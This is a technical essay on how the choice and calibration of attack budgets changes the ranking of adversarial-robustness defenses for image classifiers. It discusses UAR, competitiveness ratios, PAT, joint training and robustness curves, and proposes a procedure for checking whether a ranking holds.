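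Their website plots a defense's accuracy against each attack next to the accuracy of a model trained on that attack. This is probably the most informative use of the references. A defense that generalizes well stays close to the reference for every attack, while one that fails against warps has a cluster of points far below the rest.

Dai and colleagues also reduce the picture to one number, the stability constant:

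SC(h) = maximum of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

P₁ is an attack within the defense's own training budget, or no attack, and P₂ is any other test attack whose reference error is within 3 points of P₁'s. The idea is that a defense's accuracy shouldn't change abruptly when the attacker switches to an equally difficult attack. Lower values are better.

The published constants run from 1.75 to 5,823, and the large ones look unreliable. Accuracies range from 0 to 1, so two of them can differ by at most 1. A constant of 5,823 therefore requires two attacks whose reference errors differ by no more than 1/5,823, or 0.017 percentage points, which is fewer than two of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Retraining the references could easily change a gap this small severalfold, and the constant would change with it.

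Dai and colleagues report that widening the 3-point window, or narrowing it to 1 point, generally left the constants unchanged. This may offer little reassurance, because one would expect the same result if near ties determine the constants, since a near tie falls inside every window. The constants also depend on which attacks count as P₁, so Dai and colleagues compare only defenses trained on the same attack.

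Dropping the denominator would fix the main problem. A tester can report the largest difference in accuracy between a training attack and any test attack whose reference error is within 3 points of the training attack's. If a defense has 60% accuracy against L2 and 20% against an equally difficult warp, this gap is 40 points. Retraining the references would probably change the gap much less than it would change the normalized score.

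### Which score for which question

| Question | Suitable score | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| How close does the defense come to training on the attack, over a range of budgets? | UAR for each attack, then mUAR | clean accuracy and an undefended model's score |
| Does it stay close at strong budgets? | average ratio, without near-chance budgets | the reference accuracy at each budget |
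| Is there an attack it handles far worse than necessary? | worst-case ratio, without near-chance budgets | which attack and budget gave the minimum |
| Does its accuracy depend on the kind of attack when difficulty is equal? | largest accuracy gap at similar reference error | the plot of accuracy against reference accuracy |
| How much does a distortion cost this classifier? | clean accuracy minus distorted accuracy | both accuracies |
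| How often will it be right under a known distortion? | plain accuracy at a budget chosen for that use | how the tester chose the budget |

For a paper that introduces a defense and has room for only one normalized score, UAR for each attack is the safest choice, because a budget at which every model fails barely affects it. A benchmark concerned with strong attackers has more reason to average ratios, provided the reference accuracies are well above chance. In both cases, the paper should publish the accuracies of the defense and the references at every budget, so that readers can compute the score they prefer.

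## Cases in which calibration changed the verdict on a defense

### One model, two verdicts on warps

A defense can look strong at one budget and weak at another, so a paper's conclusion may depend on which budgets it tests. In 2019, Kang and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-50 trained on L2 changes of up to 9,600, twice the largest L2 budget in their calibrated set. The model withstands the Elastic attack well at small budgets but fails at large ones. Testing only mild warps would therefore suggest that L2 training protects against warping, while testing only strong warps would suggest that it doesn't.

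UAR covers both ends of the range, but it can still hide such a failure. The three smallest Elastic budgets account for 61% of the summed ATA, so a defense that matched the best reference at those three and misclassified every image at the three largest would still have a UAR of 61.

A poorly chosen range of attack strengths can also make a defense look weaker than it is. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* with deliberately skewed ranges, which leave out the small budgets for L1, Elastic and JPEG and the large ones for L∞ and L2. Over these ranges, training on any other attack seemed to give almost no protection against Elastic. Restoring the small budgets showed that these models do withstand weak Elastic attacks.

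### How far to push L∞ training

The best training budget for a defense depends on the test. The table gives results from Kang and colleagues for ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100. Every attack in mUAR was held out from these models' training.

| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | UAR against L∞ | mUAR | L2 training budget | Clean accuracy | UAR against L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
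| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 | 150 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 | 300 | 85.9% | 49.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 | 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 | 1200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 | 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 | 4800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

A tester who looks only at L∞ would choose the model with a training budget of 16, while one who looks at held-out attacks would choose a model with a budget of 4 or 8. Between training budgets of 4 and 32, UAR against L∞ rises from 72.1 to 88.1 while mUAR falls from 42.3 to 31.8.

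The 13-point fall in clean accuracy over the same range does not seem to explain the lower mUAR, because the L2 model trained at 4,800 classifies even fewer clean images correctly (68.3%) and still has an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues suggest that large L∞ budgets make the model fit L∞ changes at the expense of everything else, and the L2 results support that explanation.

Whether L2 training beats L∞ training depends on which budgets the tester pairs. In the table, L∞ training does better on mUAR in the first three rows and L2 training does better in the last three, but the rows pair budgets only by their position. If the tester instead pairs L∞ budgets of 1 to 16 with L2 budgets of 300 to 4,800, as the same team did in their earlier study, L2 training does better in all five pairs.

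Pairing by clean accuracy is fairer, because both kinds of training give up clean accuracy for robustness. The L∞ model trained at 4 has 83.9% clean accuracy and an mUAR of 42.3. Interpolating between the L2 models trained at 600 and 1,200 gives about the same mUAR at that clean accuracy, so the two methods tie. L2 training does better at lower clean accuracy, where the L2 model trained at 1,200 beats the L∞ model trained at 8 on both clean accuracy and mUAR. L2 training is therefore the better choice if clean accuracy of 82% or less is acceptable, and otherwise the choice makes little difference.

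### Equally visible attacks, unequal error rates

Which attack is strongest depends on whether strength is measured by visibility or difficulty. For each budget in their 2020 human study, Laidlaw and colleagues also report the attack's success rate against a classifier trained on that attack. Clean errors count as successes, so this is the classifier's error rate. The last two columns below are calculated from the published values, using the budgets matched at 25% perceptibility. The final column subtracts the clean error of the model trained at the medium budget.

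| Attack | Error at medium budget | Error at large budget | Error at 25% perceptibility | The same, minus clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.0% | 88.5% | 69% | 44 points |
| L∞ | 44.3% | 55.7% (doubtful) | 50% | 32 points |
| StAdv | 34.7% | 55.4% | 43% | 20 points |
| JPEG | 25.2% | 44.0% | 30% | 15 points |
| ReColorAdv | 30.8% | 71.1% | 21% | 11 points |

ReColorAdv is the second hardest of the five attacks to withstand at the large budgets, but the easiest at equal visibility. It was strong at its large budget mainly because its changes were so visible that people called 75% of the image pairs different.

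Suppose a defense has 35% accuracy under each of the five attacks at 25% perceptibility. Its robustness is uneven when compared with models trained on each attack, although its raw accuracies suggest otherwise. Against L2, it beats the L2-trained model, which reaches only about 31%. Against ReColorAdv, its accuracy is less than half of the 79% that a model trained on that attack reaches.

The L∞ error at the large budget, 55.7%, looks like a misprint. It exactly matches the *accuracy* of the L∞-trained model at the medium budget. The second doubling of the budget adds between 1.6 and 3.3 times as much error as the first for the other four attacks, but less than the first for L∞ if 55.7% is correct. If L∞ followed the other attacks, its error would be between 67% and 90% at the large budget and between about 55% and 67% at 25% perceptibility. L∞ would still fall between StAdv and L2, so the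 order in the table doesn't depend on the doubtful number.

A badly chosen budget can make L2 look like the weak attack instead. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) describes L2 attacks as invisible but disappointing at causing errors. Its L2 budget for ImageNet is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. Laidlaw and colleagues' medium budget is 19 times as large, and people still called only 12% of those image pairs different. At the 0.25 budget, one adversarially trained ImageNet model kept 65.0% accuracy under L2, close to its clean accuracy of 70.0%. Under L∞ with a budget of 0.015, or about 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, it kept 37.9%. The gap mostly reflects the two budgets, because L2 is the strongest of the five attacks when their budgets are set so that people notice them equally often.

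Tran and colleagues propose an attack that chooses for every pixel whether to follow the L1, L2 or L∞ attack, then projects each group of pixels into that norm's own budget. It lowers the same model's accuracy to 31.7%, 6 points below L∞ alone. But the attacker can use all three budgets in one picture, so some of those 6 points may come from a larger total budget. Comparing finished images at the same distance from their originals would separate the effect of the larger budget from the effect of mixing norms.

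### Perceptual training at comparable budgets

For PAT, the winning defense depends on the training budget rather than the test budget. Laidlaw and colleagues compare PAT-self, which measures LPIPS with the network being trained, and PAT-AlexNet, which measures it with a fixed AlexNet. They summarize results mainly by union accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly under every attack in a set. For CIFAR-10, the set is L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

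| Training | LPIPS training budget | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT-AlexNet | 1.0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 0.7 | 80.0% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 33.2% | 71.5% | 16.7% |
| PAT-self | 0.5 | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT-self, attacking every picture | 0.5 | 74.5% | 29.8% | 33.5% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
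| PAT-self, with projection | 0.5 | 83.9% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 17.9% | 73.3% | 5.8% |
| PAT-self | 0.4 | 84.1% | 31.1% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 67.4% | 4.9% |
| Joint training on all four attacks | – | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

PAT-AlexNet at a budget of 1.0 has a higher union accuracy than PAT-self at 0.5 (27.8% against 21.9%), but the budgets can't be compared directly because LPIPS distances depend on the network. On average, the test images lie 13% beyond PAT-AlexNet's training budget (1.13 against 1.0) and 76% beyond PAT-self's (0.88 against 0.5), so PAT-self has to generalize much further.

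To make the comparison with PAT-self more even, Laidlaw and colleagues retrained PAT-AlexNet with a budget of 0.7, and its union accuracy fell to 16.7%. They say the test images then lie about 80% beyond the training budget, but 1.13 is only 61% above 0.7. Matching PAT-self's 76% would take a budget of about 0.64, so 0.7 slightly favored PAT-AlexNet, which still did worse than PAT-self.

Nearly all of the change comes from StAdv, where PAT-AlexNet's accuracy drops from 64.5% to 33.2%. The smaller training budget of 0.7 improves accuracy against L∞ and L2 by 7 and 8 points, so testing only pixel norms would have made it look like the better budget. At comparable budgets, the two methods have nearly the same mean accuracy over the four attacks, with 45.6% for PAT-self and 45.3% for PAT-AlexNet.

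The choice of which pictures to attack during training matters almost as much as the choice of network. By default, PAT attacks only the pictures that the model already labels correctly, which preserves clean accuracy. When PAT-self attacks every picture, its union accuracy rises to 26.8% and its clean accuracy falls to 74.5%. Both figures are close to those of PAT-AlexNet at 1.0, so most of PAT-AlexNet's original lead could come from harder training rather than from AlexNet measuring distance better.

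The comparison with joint training is just as sensitive. PAT-self barely beats it, 21.9% to 21.4%, and falls far behind if the training images have to stay inside the budget or if the budget shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. Joint training might also improve with larger budgets, since it used each attack only at its test budget, and models trained on StAdv or ReColorAdv alone did much better when trained at twice that budget. Whatever the budget, PAT needs only about a quarter of joint training's time and no knowledge of the test attacks.

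### Two leaderboards with different leaders

MultiRobustBench ranks 16 defenses by both average and worst-case competitiveness ratio (CR). In the 2023 rankings that Dai and colleagues report, no defense is in the top three on both measures.

| Ranking | Defense | Clean accuracy | CR | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | joint L1, L2 and L∞ training with learned noise and extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 | WRN-28-10 |
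| Average, 2nd | L2 training with a million synthetic pictures | 91.79% | 65.44 | WRN-28-10 |
| Average, 3rd | the joint method without extra data | 81.45% | 63.54 | WRN-28-10 |
| Worst case, 1st | PAT with variation regularization | 72.47% | 3.30 | ResNet-50 |
| Worst case, 2nd | PAT | 71.58% | 3.04 | ResNet-50 |
| Worst case, 3rd | manifold regularization | 72.14% | 2.47 | ResNet-18 |

(Variation regularization penalizes a model for giving different outputs on two attacked versions of a picture. Manifold regularization uses random changes instead of attacks and penalizes differences in which of the network's units are active.)

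The reversal is fairly modest, because the three defenses that lead the worst-case ranking place fourth to sixth in the average ranking. The worst-case order also depends on the formula. Dai and colleagues tried dividing each defense's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy. That denominator is the same for every defense, so this formula ranks them by lowest raw accuracy. The same three defenses stay on top, but in reverse order.

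Strong budgets have a large influence on the average. The five strongest of the 20 strengths in each family make up 45 of the 181 settings, or a quarter of the score. A defense that failed completely on those 45 could not score above 75 without exceeding the references elsewhere. First and second place are 2.32 points apart, and a 9.3-point change in the ratio over those 45 settings would close that gap. If the reference models had 20% accuracy there (an assumed figure), that change would be less than 2 points of raw accuracy.

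The top three defenses kept their order when Dai and colleagues divided the average accuracy by the average reference accuracy, which gives strong budgets less weight. This suggests that their ranking doesn't depend on these settings alone.

Differences in training data and architecture also complicate the comparison. The joint method gained 4.2 points from extra data, more than the gap between first and second place. Without that data it ranks third, behind a defense that did use extra data. The three defenses with the best average scores all use WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, while the references and the defenses with the best worst-case scores use ordinary ResNets. The effect of this difference is hard to predict, since larger ResNets scored lower than smaller ones in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

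The defenses also differ in how many of the test settings their training covered. Of the 181 settings, counting clean images, the joint methods' training budgets cover 16 and the L2 method's cover 5. PAT's training covers 21, because it used an LPIPS budget of 1 and the benchmark's LPIPS attacks stop at 0.5. LPIPS, one of the nine attack families, is therefore not held out for PAT at any strength.

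A benchmark made up only of warps would have ranked different defenses first. An L∞-trained model that ranks seventh overall has the highest average ratio against Elastic, and PAT, which ranks sixth, has the highest against StAdv.

The best length of training depends on which score is used. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PAT for 200 epochs and tested it every five epochs. Average CR generally rose during training while worst-case CR fell, and the Elastic attack alone caused the fall. Someone who chose the training length by worst-case CR would stop early, partly because a nearly untrained network predicts classes at random and so keeps about 10% accuracy under any attack.

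Changing the test attacks can also produce an apparent record. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PAT and extra synthetic images, and it reached an average CR of 69.14, which they called the best so far. But for the three pixel norms, they tested it with weaker, less compute-intensive attacks than they used for the leaderboard, and they say the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The model's 1.4-point lead is therefore poor evidence of a better defense.

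### Joint training and its budgets

Joint training trains a model on several attacks in the hope that it will withstand all of them. Dai and colleagues describe the main methods. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed two in 2019. AVG updates the model on the average loss over the attacks, and MAX updates it only on the attack with the highest loss for each image. In 2020, Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter refined MAX by choosing among the norms at every step of the attack instead of once at the end.

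Increasing an attack's budget, often called its radius in this work, raises its loss, so MAX selects it for more images. If its loss is highest on nearly every image, MAX amounts to training on that attack alone, though it still has to generate all the others.

The ImageNet-100 results of Kang and colleagues look very much like this. They used MAX on pairs of L∞ and L2 budgets.

| L∞ and L2 budgets | ATA of each | Joint training: UAR against L∞ | L2 training alone: UAR against L∞ | Joint training: mUAR | L2 training alone: mUAR |
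|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 300 | 84.6, 83.5 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 33.6 | 33.3 |
| 2 and 600 | 82.1, 79.6 | 62.8 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 and 1200 | 76.2, 72.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| 8 and 2400 | 66.9, 59.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 16 and 4800 | 40.1, 19.9 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 50.9 | 50.5 |

The jointly trained models are almost indistinguishable from models trained on L2 alone. In the last row, joint training reaches a UAR of 81.5 against L∞, compared with 89.1 for L∞ training at the same budget of 16. L2 has the lower ATA in every pair, so it is the harder attack and probably had the higher loss on most images.

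Kang and colleagues conclude that joint training adds little for twice the compute. That is true of these pairs, but all of the pairs favor L2. Under ATA, an L∞ budget of 8 matches an L2 budget of about 1,610, not 2,400. A joint model trained at 8 and 1,610 would be a better test of the method.

The pairs with Elastic are harder to explain. At budgets of 4 for L∞ and 2 for Elastic, the joint model scores 68 against L∞ and 63 against Elastic, not far below the 72 and 68 of the models trained on one attack. Doubling both budgets gives 35 and 65, and Elastic seems to dominate. Doubling them again gives 69 and 43, with L∞ apparently dominant instead. Based on ATA, L∞ should dominate in both of the larger pairs, so the prediction is wrong for the middle one. Unstable training is a plausible cause, and only repeated runs could rule it out.

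On CIFAR-10, the usual budgets for joint training have a different balance. The jointly trained models on MultiRobustBench used 8/255 for L∞, 128/255 for L2 and 2000/255 for L1. Interpolating in Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 values gives a rough idea of how hard each attack is:

| Attack | Budget (0 to 1 scale) | Interpolated ATA |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8/255 | 71% |
| L2 | 128/255, or about 0.5 | 82% |
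| L2 | 1, as in Laidlaw and colleagues | 71% |
| L1 | 2000/255, or about 7.8 | 69% |
| L1 | 12, as in Tran and colleagues | 61% |

With the MultiRobustBench budgets, L∞ and L1 are about equally hard and L2 is much easier. MAX would rarely select L2, so models trained with it are in effect trained on L∞ and L1. An L2 budget of 1 would make L2 as hard as L∞. Tran and colleagues use an L1 budget of 12, which makes L1 the hardest of the three, and they acknowledge that people can easily see L1 attacks on CIFAR images. Their finding that L∞-trained defenses are weak against L1 partly reflects that large budget. The ATA values come from attacks that aim at one particular wrong class, and newer L1 attacks may be stronger, so the table is only a guide.

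How the losses are combined can shift the balance between attacks as much as the budgets do. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained models on L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv together. For each attack, the table gives each joint model's accuracy as a share of the accuracy of a model trained on that attack alone.

| Method | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
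| AVG | 81% | 83% | 38% | 100% | 14.7% |
| MAX | 52% | 64% | 74% | 98% | 21.4% |
| One random attack at each training step | 45% | 49% | 2% | 72% | 0.7% |

AVG does well against L∞ and L2 attacks, which are similar enough that training on one helps with the other. StAdv differs from both, so training on them adds little robustness to it. MAX puts more weight on whichever attack the model handles worst, which improves robustness to StAdv but reduces it for L∞ and L2. Testing with a smaller StAdv budget could easily reverse the order of AVG and MAX on union accuracy, since MAX's only clear advantage is against StAdv.

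### Conclusions that survive a change of budgets

Some findings hold however the budgets are matched. The simplest way to get one is to compare two defenses under the same attack at each budget tested, because stretching or shrinking the ε scale can't affect the comparison. Kang and colleagues deliberately limited their 2019 conclusions to findings of this kind.

Robustness to Elastic transfers badly, and no choice of L∞ budget would change that. Training on Elastic at budgets of 4 and above generally raised accuracy against strong Elastic attacks and lowered it against all the other families. As the Elastic training budget grows from 2 to 8, UAR rises from 68 to 91 against Elastic and falls from 37 to 31 against L∞.

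Another case is the advantage of L2 training over L∞ training against strong attacks. Against the stronger half of the attacks tested, a single L2 model trained at 4,800 did about as well as or better than L∞ training, even when the best L∞ training budget was chosen separately for each attack. No other choice of L∞ budget would therefore change the result. The finding doesn't extend to weak attacks, where the L2 model's low clean accuracy hurts it.

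A larger training budget also doesn't make warp training effective against pixel changes. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the StAdv training budget on CIFAR-10, accuracy against StAdv rose by 22 points, but accuracy against L∞ rose only from 0.1% to 0.2% and against L2 from 0.2% to 0.5%. Training on ReColorAdv at twice the budget likewise left accuracy against StAdv at 0.3%.

On MultiRobustBench, each of the 16 defenses does worse than random guessing under at least one attack. Changing the reference that the scoring formula divides by wouldn't alter this worst-case result, but leaving out the strongest attack budgets might, because accuracy can only rise as an attack gets weaker.

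## Testing whether a ranking depends on the calibration

A ranking of defenses is usually based on one budget per attack, and another tester could have chosen different budgets for equally good reasons. Checking whether the order would stay the same with different budgets takes extra test runs but usually no extra training.

### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed measuring a classifier's error as a function of the budget. For a classifier f and a norm n, the robustness curve is

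r(ε) = P(some x′ with n(x′ − x) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y)

where x is a randomly drawn picture and y is its label. The curve starts at the clean error and can only rise, because each picture joins it at the smallest budget that makes the classifier mislabel it. Subtracting the curve from 1 gives accuracy against budget.

When two such curves cross, accuracy at a single budget can't show which classifier is more robust. Suppose half the pictures lie very close to classifier A's decision boundary and half lie very far from it, while all of them lie at the same intermediate distance from B's. As the budget increases past that distance, A's accuracy stays at 50% while B's drops from 100% to 0%.

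Real defenses also change rank as the attack budget changes. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested small networks on CIFAR-10 at three common L∞ budgets. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| L∞ budget | Adversarial training | Training on a provable bound | Margin training plus attacks | Margin training for several norms |
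|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

(The second method minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Margin training penalizes decision boundaries that pass close to the training pictures.)

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, though only by a point. Straight-line interpolation suggests that the provable-bound method overtakes it at about 1.9/255. Researchers who tested only at 1/255 would therefore recommend a different method from those who tested only at 4/255. Risse and colleagues counted 22 robustness papers at three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget.

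Testing a few more budgets doesn't rule out crossings entirely. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier wins at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. But accuracy can't rise with the budget, which limits what can happen between two tested budgets ε₁ and ε₂. If

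Acc(f, ε₂) ≥ Acc(g, ε₁)

then f is at least as accurate as g everywhere between them. The provable-bound method has 27% accuracy at 8/255, less than the 32% of adversarial training at 4/255, so the table doesn't exclude two further crossings in that interval. A test at 6/255 might.

Error curves can also show that a defense was trained too closely to one budget. On two datasets of small grayscale images, Risse and colleagues found that a defense's error curve changed slope near the budget used in training. Training may have pushed decision boundaries just past that point. Moving the test budget slightly across such a bend could change the defense's score considerably.

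The curves should end at the strength where the labels are no longer valid. For visible attacks, this is the recognizability limit. Pixel norms also have a geometric limit, set by the distance between classes. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between two pictures of different classes and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs, on the 0-to-1 scale. Accuracy and robustness begin to conflict at half this distance, rather than at the full distance as they claim, because the picture midway between the two is within budget of both and can receive only one label. For the closest traffic signs, half the distance is about 9 levels out of 255, just above the common budget of 8.

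### No conversion suits every model

It would be convenient if one exchange rate between two attacks made them equally hard for all models. Göpfert and colleagues show why this fails even for linear classifiers, which label a picture by the sign of w·x + b. The distances from a picture to the decision boundary are

L∞ distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ and L2 distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

For any one classifier, the L2 distance is therefore a fixed multiple, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, of the L∞ distance. Switching norms only stretches that classifier's curve, and converting the budget can undo the stretch exactly. But the multiple differs between classifiers, from 1 for one that uses a single pixel value to √d (about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture) for one that weighs all d values equally. An L2 budget that matches a given L∞ budget for the first classifier is far too small for the second.

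For a nonlinear classifier, a point's L2 distance to the decision boundary need not be a fixed multiple of its L∞ distance. Göpfert and colleagues construct a classifier with a curved boundary and place every point at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary, but at varying L∞ distances. As the attack budget grows, the error rate jumps from zero to 100% at a single L2 budget, but rises in steps under L∞.

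Rankings can therefore change between norms. Risse and colleagues compared two of their CIFAR-10 models, one trained for L2 and one for several norms. At budgets typical of the literature, the L2 model was more robust to L∞ attacks (2/255) and the multi-norm model was more robust to L2 attacks (0.1). Calibration by reference models has the same problem, because budgets that make two attacks equally hard for the reference models may not make them equally hard for the defenses being tested.

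### A procedure for testing the ranking

1. Measure clean accuracy and accuracy at five or six budgets for every defense and attack. Each budget should be double the last, and the range should extend past every calibrated budget under consideration.
2. For each pair of defenses, find the attacks on which their curves cross, and interpolate the budgets where this happens. Add a test near each crossing.
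3. Rank the defenses under at least two calibrations, such as 25% perceptibility and an ATA of 70%.
4. Vary the budgets within their uncertainty, read the accuracies off the curves, and rank the defenses again. Repeat this a few thousand times.
5. Report the rank correlation between the calibrations, the share of redrawn budgets under which the leader changes, and the attacks responsible.

If one defense's curve lies above another's for every attack, the tester can stop at the second step for that pair, because no choice of budgets within the tested range can reverse their order. This holds whether the tester averages plain accuracies or divides them by references first. If the curves cross, the crossing matters only if it is near budgets that someone could reasonably choose.

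The two calibrations in the third step should use different kinds of criteria, since two perceptibility thresholds may move all the budgets in the same direction. Switching from 25% perceptibility to an ATA of 70% barely changes the L∞ budget but more than triples the JPEG budget. Crossings in the JPEG curves are therefore most likely to affect the comparison between these two calibrations.

For the fourth step, the tester can draw each budget as

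ln ε = ln ε̂ + s × z, with s = (ln ε_high − ln ε_low)/3.92

where ε̂ is the calibrated budget, ε_low and ε_high are the ends of its 95% interval, and z is a standard normal draw. The StAdv budget matched at 25% perceptibility was 0.066, with an interval of about 0.055 to 0.078, so s is about 0.09. Sampling errors can vary independently between attacks, but the threshold should change for all attacks at once, because a tester who prefers 35% would apply it everywhere. The redraws need no model runs, since the curves already exist.

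Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n defenses without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is how many places a defense moves. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the CIFAR-10 table, the four methods move by 3, 2, 0 and 1 places between 1/255 and 8/255, so Σd² is 14 and ρ is −0.4.

### The lower envelope of many attacks

A curve is only as good as the search behind it, and two curves may cross merely because one search works badly on one of the defenses. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, studied this from the attacker's side. They split known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss function, the norm and the optimizer, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. None was best at every budget, so they define an ideal attacker who picks the best attack for each budget b:

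E(b) = min over A of Acc(A, b)

An attack's score is the area between its accuracy curve and the lower envelope of all the accuracy curves, so an attack that stays close to the envelope at all budgets scores best.

Ranking attacks by area avoids an error that a single cutoff can produce. On MNIST, the attacks DeepFool and FAB made accuracy fall almost vertically at tiny budgets but never brought it below 1%. Both therefore counted as failures when attacks were ranked by the budget needed to get below 1%. The best attack also depends on the model. On MNIST, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model under an L2 budget had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one.

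To compare defenses, a tester can run several searches within each attack family and use the lowest accuracy at each attack strength (the envelope) as the defense's curve. Counting a picture as lost when any search fools it can lower the curve further. If two searches each fool 30% of the pictures, with no overlap, the envelope is at 70% accuracy and the picture-by-picture count is at 40%.

Extending the envelope across warps, fog and pixel noise is harder because their budgets have no common unit. It would need a shared scale of strength, s:

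E(s) = min over families A of Acc(A, ε_A(s))

where ε_A(s) is the budget at which attack A reaches strength s. The scale could be perceptibility, a computed distance or reference error. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that LPIPS could take the place of the norm in their framework, but a substitute for the norm also has to tell the attack how to move. Their L∞ attacks step along the sign of the gradient, and their L2 attacks rescale the gradient to unit length. Warps and fog need gradients with respect to the arrows or the fog's inputs, and LPIPS needs the costlier step that PPGD approximates.

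The extended envelope would also depend on the calibration it was supposed to test. Setting StAdv's budgets too high would make StAdv form the envelope at strengths where a fairly matched warp would not. The tester should therefore build the envelope on two scales and check whether the same families form it on both. The area similarly depends on the choice of axis, because a logarithmic axis gives small budgets more weight than a linear one and may produce a different ranking.

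Compute is another obstacle. Sheatsley and colleagues used no images larger than CIFAR-10's, and running 576 attacks per defense would be impractical on ImageNet. It would be more realistic to run a few searches per family, chosen to differ from one another. Most of the 576 attacks converged in under 100 steps, so shorter runs could also save compute, provided the tester checks convergence on each defense.

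### PAT's lead on ImageNet-100

The results of Laidlaw and colleagues on ImageNet-100 show how much a tester can learn without new experiments. The top five rows give their published accuracies at the medium budgets. The remaining rows are calculated from their results, and of these figures the paper reports only the five-attack means of the two PAT models.

| Test | PAT-self | PAT-AlexNet | L2 training |
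|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 45.0% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| L2 | 37.7% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| JPEG | 53.0% | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| StAdv | 51.3% | 39.0% | 22.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 45.1% | 40.8% | 31.2% |
| Mean of all five | 46.4% | 44.7% | 39.5% |
| Mean share of reference accuracy | 77.4% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| Mean of L∞, L2 and JPEG | 45.2% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| Mean of all five, with StAdv and ReColorAdv budgets at zero | 56.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |

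PAT-self has the best average accuracy over the five attacks. Dividing each accuracy by that of a model trained on the same attack doesn't change the ranking, so differences in difficulty between the attacks don't explain the lead. But over only L∞, L2 and JPEG, PAT-self comes last and the other two models tie. Its lead comes entirely from StAdv and ReColorAdv, and StAdv accounts for 5.7 points of PAT-self's 6.9-point lead over L2 training.

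The L2-trained model was trained on the L2 attack, so including that attack favors it. Leaving L2 out doesn't change the order. The means over the other four attacks are 48.6%, 45.6% and 39.2%. With only L∞ and JPEG, PAT-self has 49.0% and the other two again tie, at about 51.4%.

Laidlaw and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 31.5% for the L2-trained model on attacks it hadn't trained on, but its four accuracies average 39.2%. For the other models trained on one attack, the reported means match the sum of the four held-out accuracies divided by five instead of four. The same error would give 31.3% for the L2-trained model, close to the reported value. The paper's reported gain of around 15 points against unseen attacks is therefore too large. On the same four attacks, PAT-self leads L2 training by 9.4 points.

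The bottom two rows of the table show the two extremes of calibration. Raising the StAdv and ReColorAdv budgets until every model fails adds zero to every total, so the ranking is the same as if those attacks were left out. Lowering both budgets to zero replaces the two accuracies with clean accuracy, which is 72.6% for PAT-self, 75.7% for PAT-AlexNet and 75.3% for L2 training. PAT-self comes last of the three at both extremes and leads only for budgets in between, so whether it leads depends on how these two attacks are calibrated.

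PAT-self has lower clean accuracy than the other two models but higher accuracy at the medium StAdv and ReColorAdv budgets, so its curves must cross theirs at smaller budgets. If accuracy fell linearly from the clean value, PAT-self would overtake PAT-AlexNet at a ReColorAdv budget of about 0.025. ReColorAdv was much more visible than the other attacks at its medium budget, and matching it at 25% perceptibility would lower that budget from 0.06 to 0.039. This is still above the estimated crossing, and PAT-self's lead in the five-attack mean would shrink only from 1.7 to 1.2 points.

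This estimate doesn't establish how the models rank, because a real accuracy curve may bend and the other four budgets would also rise under the same calibration. Testing the three models on five attacks at the matched budgets would take 15 attack runs. Training each model again with another seed would also help, since a lead of 1 or 2 points may disappear after retraining.

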